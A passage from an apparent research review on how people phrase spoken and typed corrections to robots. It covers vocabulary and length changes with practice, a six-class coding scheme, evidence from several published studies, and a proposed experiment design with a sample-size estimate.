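According to the list of abilities given to speakers, the robot would know "some objects" but not all, so by practicing they learned, among other things, which words worked. Practice may therefore change how people talk mainly by changing what they believe about the robot.

SCOUT allows a rough test of this because the researchers automated the robot's side of the conversation in stages. A person drove the robot in all four experiments. Each row below covers 30 dialogues, which were randomly sampled for the third experiment. An utterance here is usually a single request, so the averages are lower than those for whole instructions.

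| Experiment | What handled the conversation | Robot and building | Words per utterance | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person typing replies | Real | 5.4 | 738 |
| 2 | A person choosing replies with buttons | Real | 5.1 | 661 |
| 3 | A person choosing replies with buttons | Simulated | 4.5 | 675 |
| 4 | Speech recognition and dialogue software | Simulated | 3.3 | 320 |

When software took over the conversation, speakers' vocabulary fell by more than half. The speech recogniser got about a quarter of the words wrong. Lukin and colleagues suspect that people resorted to simpler terms or hesitated to try new ones. Different people took part in each experiment, but chance differences between speakers are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

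The speakers in the fourth experiment also had three sessions of practice. Practice may therefore lead to longer remarks when a robot understands nearly everything and shorter ones when it often mishears. Consistent with this, people with higher trust scores in the first two experiments gave the robot longer instructions (a correlation of 0.33), although the researchers had too little data to separate the effect of trust from lasting differences between speakers.

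The pace of replies may also affect how much people say. The operator could answer faster with buttons than by typing, and speakers fitted 46 exchanges into each 20-minute search instead of 34. They used about 7 words per exchange with the buttons and 11 with typed replies. That difference is larger than the change over three sessions, so a study of practice needs to keep the robot's response time constant.

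People also form beliefs about how well a robot moves. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised an arm in the same kind of 64-attempt block-placing task as in the research on correction timing, and corrected it by hand. The arm was on course to succeed in 48 attempts for half of the participants and in 16 for the other half. The researchers said that the robot was learning from the corrections, but it followed preset paths.

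People interrupted the good robot sooner than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and let it carry on for longer. When the arm took ordinary, efficient paths, people stepped in after an average of 13.5 seconds with the good robot and 14.3 seconds with the poor one. The gap was slightly larger when the arm exaggerated its path to make its target obvious. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

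The paper also reports that people left 11.3% of the poor robot's failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. They reportedly also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the attempts in which the good robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot.

The figures for missed corrections conflict with another pair in the same paper, the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures. We can work out what that share should be:

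| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts heading for failure | 48 | 16 |
| Attempts heading for success | 16 | 48 |
| Failures that people missed, as printed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that should then be failures | 26% | 1% |
| The same share, as printed | 4.1% | 7.1% |

If people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's 48 failures, they missed about five. They also left about 16 successes uncorrected, so failures should make up roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, not 4.1%. The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the labels on these two percentages. If people missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures, about two of the 18 uncorrected attempts would be failures, or 11%, which is close to the printed 11.3%. The good robot's numbers also roughly fit once the labels are switched. In that case, people missed more of the good robot's failures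 (7.1%) than of the poor robot's (4.1%), as the researchers had originally predicted.

The figures for needless corrections may have a similar problem. If 9.8% and 2.0% are really shares of all corrections, the good robot's share could be higher just because it succeeded three times as often, which gave people more chances to correct it needlessly.

People interrupted the good robot sooner, and this finding doesn't depend on any of these rates. They also let more failures pass in the first half of the session than in the second, and switching the labels wouldn't reverse that. Practice therefore seems to have made them better at noticing when to step in.

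All these corrections were physical, and people might be more willing to say "no" to a robot that performs poorly than to grab it 48 times. But Kim and colleagues found that vocal reactions to the robotic dinosaur depended on how well it had recently performed, which suggests that a robot's performance affects spoken feedback too.

### Training in robotics

Nobody seems to have compared the words roboticists and newcomers use when correcting the same robot aloud. The study by Abi Nader and colleagues comes close, but its experts corrected an arm and its non-experts corrected a car, so the difference in task could explain why the non-experts' phrases were harder for the system to use.

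*Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement* (2025) compares how roboticists and non-roboticists steer a robot using a virtual copy of it. With gestures alone, roboticists took 195 seconds on average and non-roboticists took 231. When they could also use voice commands, the two groups took about the same time. Speech may therefore help people without training keep up, but the commands were for steering the robot rather than correcting it, and the study compared the groups' speed and errors, not their wording.

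Much of the published correction data comes only from experts or insiders. Examples include the commands Sanoubari and colleagues recorded, the operators' phrases in *Yell At Your Robot*, and the researchers' own corrections for LILAC and CorrectVLA. These people know what the robot can do and which phrases it is likely to handle, so their corrections probably use a narrower vocabulary than a newcomer's would.

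People new to robots often practice before an experiment's recording starts. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, all 12 participants, including five who were new to robots, first spent about ten minutes on a tutorial with two practice corrections. The paper compares the robot's learning methods but does not compare the newcomers with the other participants.

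The largest collection of instructions from people without technical training is about teaching a robot rather than correcting it. In *At Your Command!*, Weigelt, Steurer and Tichy (2020) asked 870 people to teach a household robot to greet someone, make coffee, serve drinks and set a table. About 70% had no programming experience. Participants typed their answers, but the researchers asked them to imagine the robot standing in front of them and to speak freely.

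The researchers also told participants to make clear that they were teaching a new skill, and gave them examples. Even so, 37% of the 3,168 usable answers only listed steps, such as "Look directly at the person. Wave your hand. Say 'hello'." A robot couldn't tell from such an answer whether to greet someone now or remember the steps for later.

Corrections can be ambiguous in the same way. "Use the other cup" might apply only today or from now on, and people may not think to say which. This is a problem for a robot that has to decide whether a correction is a one-time command or a lasting preference. However, Weigelt and colleagues aren't sure that their findings apply to speech.

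People with programming experience were no better than others at following the instructions. The researchers rejected about 14% of their answers and 6% of the rest, because the writers had misunderstood the task or submitted nonsense. The researchers don't compare the wording of programmers and non-programmers.

### Shorter or longer

The two guesses about practice may both be right, depending on the task. In classic experiments, two people repeatedly identify the same odd shapes, and their descriptions get shorter as they settle on names. *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that instructions got longer in a computer game where two players collected sets of cards together. One player could see the whole board and typed instructions to the other. The researchers analysed 795 games, played over four months by a group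 that was gaining experience.

The average length of players' instructions rose from 11.9 to 14.1 words, counting punctuation marks as words. But players also asked for more at once, so the number of instructions per card fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The number of words per card rose from 9.9 to 11.8, then fell to 10.7, which was still higher than at the start.

The SCOUT speakers may have been doing something similar, since they also combined more requests over time. A newcomer might say "turn left", wait, and then say "go to the door". A more practiced speaker might say "turn left, go to the door and take a picture", which is longer but asks for three things.

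Like a description of an odd shape, a correction usually conveys one thing, so practice may shorten corrections even while it lengthens instructions. "A little to the left of the cup" could become "left a bit" once the speaker knows how far the arm moves in response to "a bit". The laundry participant whose reaction had faded to a smile and "ok" by the fourth mistake fits this expectation, but is only one person. Practice could also lengthen some corrections, since someone who has learned that the robot stores what people say might add "and do that every time".

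None of the evidence on length comes from spoken corrections of a robot's actions. The SCOUT figures cover all instructions, and the card players typed messages to other people. The study of good and poor robots covers corrections made by hand, so it can only show when and how often people corrected the robot.

Researchers could test how experience affects the length of corrections by having a robot make the same mistake in each person's first and tenth sessions and counting the words used per requested change. The robot would understand one group of speakers perfectly and mishear another group a quarter of the time. If corrections get shorter in both groups, practice itself is probably the reason. If they get shorter only in the group the robot mishears, people are adapting to what they think it can understand.

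## How often corrections name what matters rather than how to move

When a robot arm is about to carry coffee over a laptop, some people say "left" and others say "not over the laptop". Most people should say something like "left" if corrections are commands, but if corrections express what people care about, many should mention the laptop or the spill, at least when they have time to speak.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often live corrections of a robot arm or a mobile robot name what matters rather than how to move. The closest figures come from a typed game between people and from a study in which researchers supplied more than half of the corrections. Neither is good evidence about live speech, but both show what a proper count would need.

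### Six classes of remark

A count needs rules for sorting remarks. These six classes cover most of what people say to correct a robot.

| Class | What the remark gives the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction or amount | Where, how far or how fast to move | "A bit more to the left" |
| Stop or continue | Whether to carry on | "Stop!" |
| Object or goal | The thing or place to act on | "The other cup" |
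| Feature or constraint | A property to respect | "Not over the laptop" |
| Evaluation | A judgement of what it did | "That was terrible" |
| Reason | The problem behind the correction | "It'll spill" |

Corrections that give a direction or an amount, or tell the robot to stop or continue, are motion-level. Corrections that state a feature or constraint are feature-level, and those that give a reason usually are too, because the person names the harm they fear. A bare "no" counts as an evaluation because it rejects what the robot is doing without offering an alternative.

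Corrections that name an object or a goal need their own class. "The other cup" specifies which cup to take but not why, so it could count as naming what matters or as saying how to move. The class is also large, since 84% of the live commands to the block-pushing arm mentioned an object or a location. Counting them all as feature-level would greatly overstate how often people say what they care about.

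Coders have to watch the scene as well as read the words. "Laptop!" names a goal if the arm is supposed to pick up the laptop, and a constraint if the arm is about to pour coffee on it.

Some corrections belong in two classes. Wang and colleagues give the example "Go slower near my arm", which names both an amount and a feature, the distance from the arm. Coders should record both, because otherwise the final share would depend on which class they preferred. The system that Yow and colleagues built can assign only one class, and it treats "Stay closer to table" as a downward movement, the same as "Move down", even though someone who says "Stay closer to table" because a dropped glass would break is naming a feature.

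Other remarks only report what is happening. Stiber and colleagues coded speech around their coffee robot sentence by sentence, separating descriptions ("Oh, it turned it off") from evaluations and from guesses about what the robot was doing. "It's tipping" is also a description, but when someone says it to correct a robot, it gives the reason for the correction.

Coders should classify a correction by its words, not its purpose. In a test of *Words2Contact* (2024), a system for telling a humanoid robot where to put its hands, the operator said "Move more to the right" to avoid a collision. The remark names only a direction. People rarely want a robot to move right for its own sake, so coding by purpose would make nearly every correction feature-level. Researchers can learn the purpose separately by asking the speaker afterwards.

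### A teaching game with 104 pairs

The largest count of this kind comes from an online game that Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) ran with 208 people in teacher–learner pairs for *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. The learner steered an on-screen robot for eight seconds and collected coloured shapes from one of four corners. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. A shape's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its form (circle, square or triangle) determined roughly how many.

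After the eight seconds, the teacher could type as many chat messages as they liked, with no time limit. Each pair played ten games, each with a new layout. The paper reports 1,040 messages, exactly one per game, so it evidently counts everything a teacher sent after a game as a single message.

The researchers sorted the feedback into three forms:

| Form | What it does | Example | Share of games |
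|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Praises or criticises what the learner did | "Not a good move" | 63% |
| Descriptive | Gives information about features | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% |
| Imperative | Names what the learner should have done | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

The shares add up to 103% because a teacher could use several forms after one game. For example, "Good try, but pink is worth more" would count as both evaluative and descriptive.

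These figures come from a classifier. The researchers labelled 685 remarks from pilot experiments and trained the classifier to recognise each form from single words and pairs of words. It then split the teachers' messages at punctuation marks and labelled each piece. Its weighted F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.86 out of 1. Common forms count for more in this score, so it can be high even if the classifier does poorly on a rare form. If the classifier wrongly found an imperative in 3% of games, half of the 6% would be mistakes.

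Much of the evaluative feedback was praise, such as "Keep it up excellent", rather than correction. Excluding evaluations, descriptions were nearly six times as common as imperatives. Of the games with a description or an imperative, between 85% and 100% had a description, depending on how many had both. This seems at first to strongly support the view that people say what they care about.

Teachers mostly described features in the early games and moved towards evaluation as learners improved. In the sixth game learners scored poorly, and the trend reversed. Descriptions may therefore be a response to failure, which would make them more like corrections than they appear from the overall figures. The shift towards evaluation could also lower the share of feature-level remarks among everything people say, even if people name features just as often when something goes wrong, so a count for robots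 should leave out praise.

The game differs from correcting a live robot in ways that favour descriptions. The learner had already finished when the teacher began to type, so a command couldn't change what it had done. The layout changed in the next game, so "Top left" was no longer useful, but "Yellow is bad" was still true. By the horizon argument, a helpful speaker should therefore prefer the description. The researchers add that the best action was hard to put into words, because the learner could pick up 124 different combinations of objects, whereas the features were a few familiar colours and shapes.

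Descriptions were also the most useful feedback for training. The study's best learning program earned 58% of the highest possible score on 100 new layouts when trained only on descriptions, compared with 50% for evaluations and 32% for imperatives. The program treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as approval. That was reasonable in this game, but a robot using the same rule would misinterpret a warning such as "laptop!" as approval.

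### What live recordings show

None of the ten most informative words in the convenience-store recordings named an object or a property. But that list would miss most speech about objects and properties. If managers had mentioned forty different objects a few times each, no single object's name would have made the list.

The managers also had little reason to name features. Raux and Nakano gave both players the same goal, and the operator could read each customer's request on the screen. The operator had a limited view of the shop and mostly needed directions, which the managers gave. In the teaching game, the learner didn't know the values of the shapes, so teachers described those. People may say whatever the listener needs to know, which would make both views right in different situations.

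*Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026) includes live speech from 12 people who used voice, touch and gesture to control shelves that moved on a wall. Most of the short remarks people made instead of moving a shelf by hand were about height, such as "a little higher up" and "move all the way down". Some of the longer remarks gave background, such as "I am a very short person, so…", a reason that would apply to every shelf the person used later. But many of these remarks were first instructions rather than corrections, and no shelf was about to cause an accident, so people had time to explain.

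Barnard and colleagues recorded 7,729 stretches of speech in their laundry study, about three-quarters of them from participants. They coded 41% as statements, 26% as questions, 13% as affirmations and 8% as fillers like "uh". Corrections were one of several categories that made up the remaining 11% or so. The share of feature-level remarks can't be calculated from these codes, because they describe the type of speech, not its content. A question can also be an action correction, as in "can you please take it out of that basket?"

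Wang and colleagues logged everything the 18 older adults said to the assistive robot, but did not report a breakdown by content. They report that the robot asked what the person meant in response to 17% of remarks. Some of those remarks may have been evaluations, such as "This doesn't feel good", but the software had misheard others.

A rough count from this study would be fairly easy to make, because the researchers logged the change the software made for each remark, including whether it applied to the whole movement or only near a part of the body. "Go slower" falls in the first group and "Go slower near my arm" in the second. Someone would still need to check the second group by hand, because "Move up a lot higher on my arm" also refers to the body but tells the robot where to go.

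Abi Nader and colleagues report only that non-experts correcting a car "often" used phrases such as "move to the right lane". The experts may have named features more directly, since the language-only version of the system worked well with them. But that version also had information about their pushes, so it could have worked well even if their remarks were vague.

### A count hidden in the accuracy figures

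Of Yow and colleagues' 225 corrections of a simulated arm, 144 were about distance from an object, 58 were about direction, and 23 were about neither. The paper doesn't report these counts, but 144 and 58 are the only whole numbers that fit the accuracy it gives for two systems on distance and direction corrections, and the other 23 are the remainder.

By this count, 71% of the corrections that fit one of the two kinds named an object to stay near or avoid. However, the researchers had supplied nine of each participant's 15 corrections. If everyone received the same nine and each phrase fit one of the two kinds, there are four possible splits for the 90 corrections that people made up themselves:

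| Supplied phrases about distance | People's own: distance | People's own: direction | People's own: neither | Share about distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 54 | 13 | 23 | 60% |
| 7 of 9 | 39 | 28 | 23 | 43% |
| 8 of 9 | 24 | 43 | 23 | 27% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 58 | 23 | 10% |

The published results are consistent with the share of corrections that name what matters being anywhere from a small minority to a clear majority. The figures are approximate because some remarks in the "neither" column, such as "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup", also name features.

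The FLEX study could provide a more useful count, because participants completed a questionnaire at the end about the preferences they had been trying to teach the robot. Comparing their answers with their 180 typed corrections would show how often someone had electronics in mind but typed only a direction. The paper's appendix includes the questions but not the corrections or the answers.

### The scheme applied to eleven remarks

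All the remarks below come from participants in published studies.

| Remark | Listener | When | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "more right" | Shop clerk | Live | Direction or amount |
| "no no", "the other way" | Shop clerk | Live | Evaluation, direction or amount |
| "stop and... ah too late" | Shop clerk | Live | Stop or continue, evaluation |
| "a little higher up" | Moving shelves | Live | Direction or amount |
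| "I am a very short person, so…" | Moving shelves | Live | Reason |
| "No, not that one" | Actor sorting laundry | Live | Evaluation, object or goal |
| "I'm not a basket, this is a basket" | Actor sorting laundry | Live | Reason, object or goal |
| "move to the right lane" | Simulated car | Live | Object or goal |
| "Top left would have been better" | Player in the teaching game | Afterwards | Evaluation, object or goal |
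| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Player in the teaching game | Afterwards | Feature or constraint |
| "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup" | Simulated arm | Afterwards | Feature or constraint |

Only the last two name a feature, and both came after the movement had finished. This selection can't be used to estimate how often people name features, because it had to include every class and because researchers tend to quote remarks that are clear or amusing.

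The laundry remark about the basket shows how much judgement the scheme requires. The participant said it, laughing, after the actor threw them a piece of clothing. The remark counts as a reason because it explains what went wrong, but it doesn't express a preference about how to handle laundry, so a strict count of feature-level remarks would leave it out.

### Whether the study's design sets the share

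People might name features more or less often depending on whether researchers tell them what to want, give them time to think, or let them believe that the robot will learn.

| Study | What participants had to aim for | Time to think | Would the listener learn? | What people named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | High-value colours and shapes | Unlimited | Yes | Features far more than actions |
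| FLEX user study | A set preference, with a goal path | Unlimited replays | Yes | No published count |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | A drive they had just watched | Little | Yes | Lanes, often, among non-experts |
| Barnard and colleagues | A list of baskets | Some, between movements | Participants believed so | Baskets and places, in the quoted remarks |
| Wang and colleagues | A spot to scratch, or a comfortable speed or pressure | Little | Only during the task | No published count |
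| Raux and Nakano | Points shared with the listener | Little | Not part of the task | Directions and amounts, in the quoted remarks |

People don't seem to name what matters just because they expect the robot to learn. The laundry participants thought they were training a robot, and the drivers knew they were teaching a car, yet the published examples are mostly about baskets and lanes. The laundry participants sorted clothes into baskets by type, so they could have taught a rule such as "socks always go there". But their instructions specified where to put each item, so they may not have thought about rules.

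The clearest pattern is that people repeat the terms researchers used to present the task. Teachers who saw point values for colours talked about colours, drivers who watched a car change lanes talked about lanes, and people with a list of baskets talked about baskets. Wang and colleagues made their feeding robot slow on purpose so that participants would adjust its speed, so "faster" was an obvious correction. One task in Yow and colleagues' tests on a real arm was to hand over an apple while staying away from a bowl and close to the table. If participants typed "stay away from the bowl", they were partly repeating the instructions.

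This pattern is a good reason to distrust any share from a study that assigned the preference in words. The wording of the task may not be the cause, since the six studies also differ in the task, the listener and whether people typed or spoke. The effect of time to think is even harder to judge, because the only study with a high share of features gave people unlimited time but also assigned the values and had a learner who played again.

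People probably name what matters, rather than how to move, in a minority of their live remarks and in a larger share of whole incidents. This is a guess, and the published data aren't enough to put a number on either share.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test all three choices with one arm that carries a cup of coloured water past an object that the water could damage. They would vary the following:

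- **The preference.** One group would hear it in words ("keep drinks away from the phone"), and another would only watch a correct path. A third would put their own notebook or bag on the table, in a waterproof cover, and hear nothing about what to want.
- **The time.** Each person would see some mistakes one second before the cup reached the object, some eight seconds before, and some in a replay.
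- **The future.** Half of each group would hear that the robot was doing the job once, and half that it would keep learning from them for the rest of the session.

Everyone would speak, so that typing couldn't affect the result. Two coders would label the words without knowing what each person had heard about the preference or the future. They should first decide only whether an incident includes a feature or a reason, and then assign the six classes. Raux and Nakano agreed less with four classes than with two, so coders would probably disagree more with six. After each mistake, the researchers would also ask what the person had been worried about. Comparing these worries with the person's words would show how often people care about a feature but name only a movement.

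Suppose people name a feature in 20% of incidents in one group and 35% in another. With independent incidents, researchers would need about 138 per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But incidents from the same person are not independent, which raises the number:

incidents needed = 138 × (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here m is the number of incidents per person and r, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how similar one person's remarks are to each other. With 12 incidents per person and an assumed r of 0.2, the total is about 442 incidents per group, or 37 people. A study with 120 people would have 40 in each preference group and 60 in each half of the comparison about the future. That is ten times the number of people who typed corrections in the FLEX study, but each session would be short.

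The most important result would come from the people with their own belongings on the table. If they rarely named a feature, even with eight seconds to speak and a robot that would do the job again, the command view would describe live corrections well. If they named features with eight seconds but not with one, people would be giving commands only when they lacked time to say what they cared about. If only the people who heard the preference in words named it, the shares from typed studies would mostly reflect what researchers had told participants to want.
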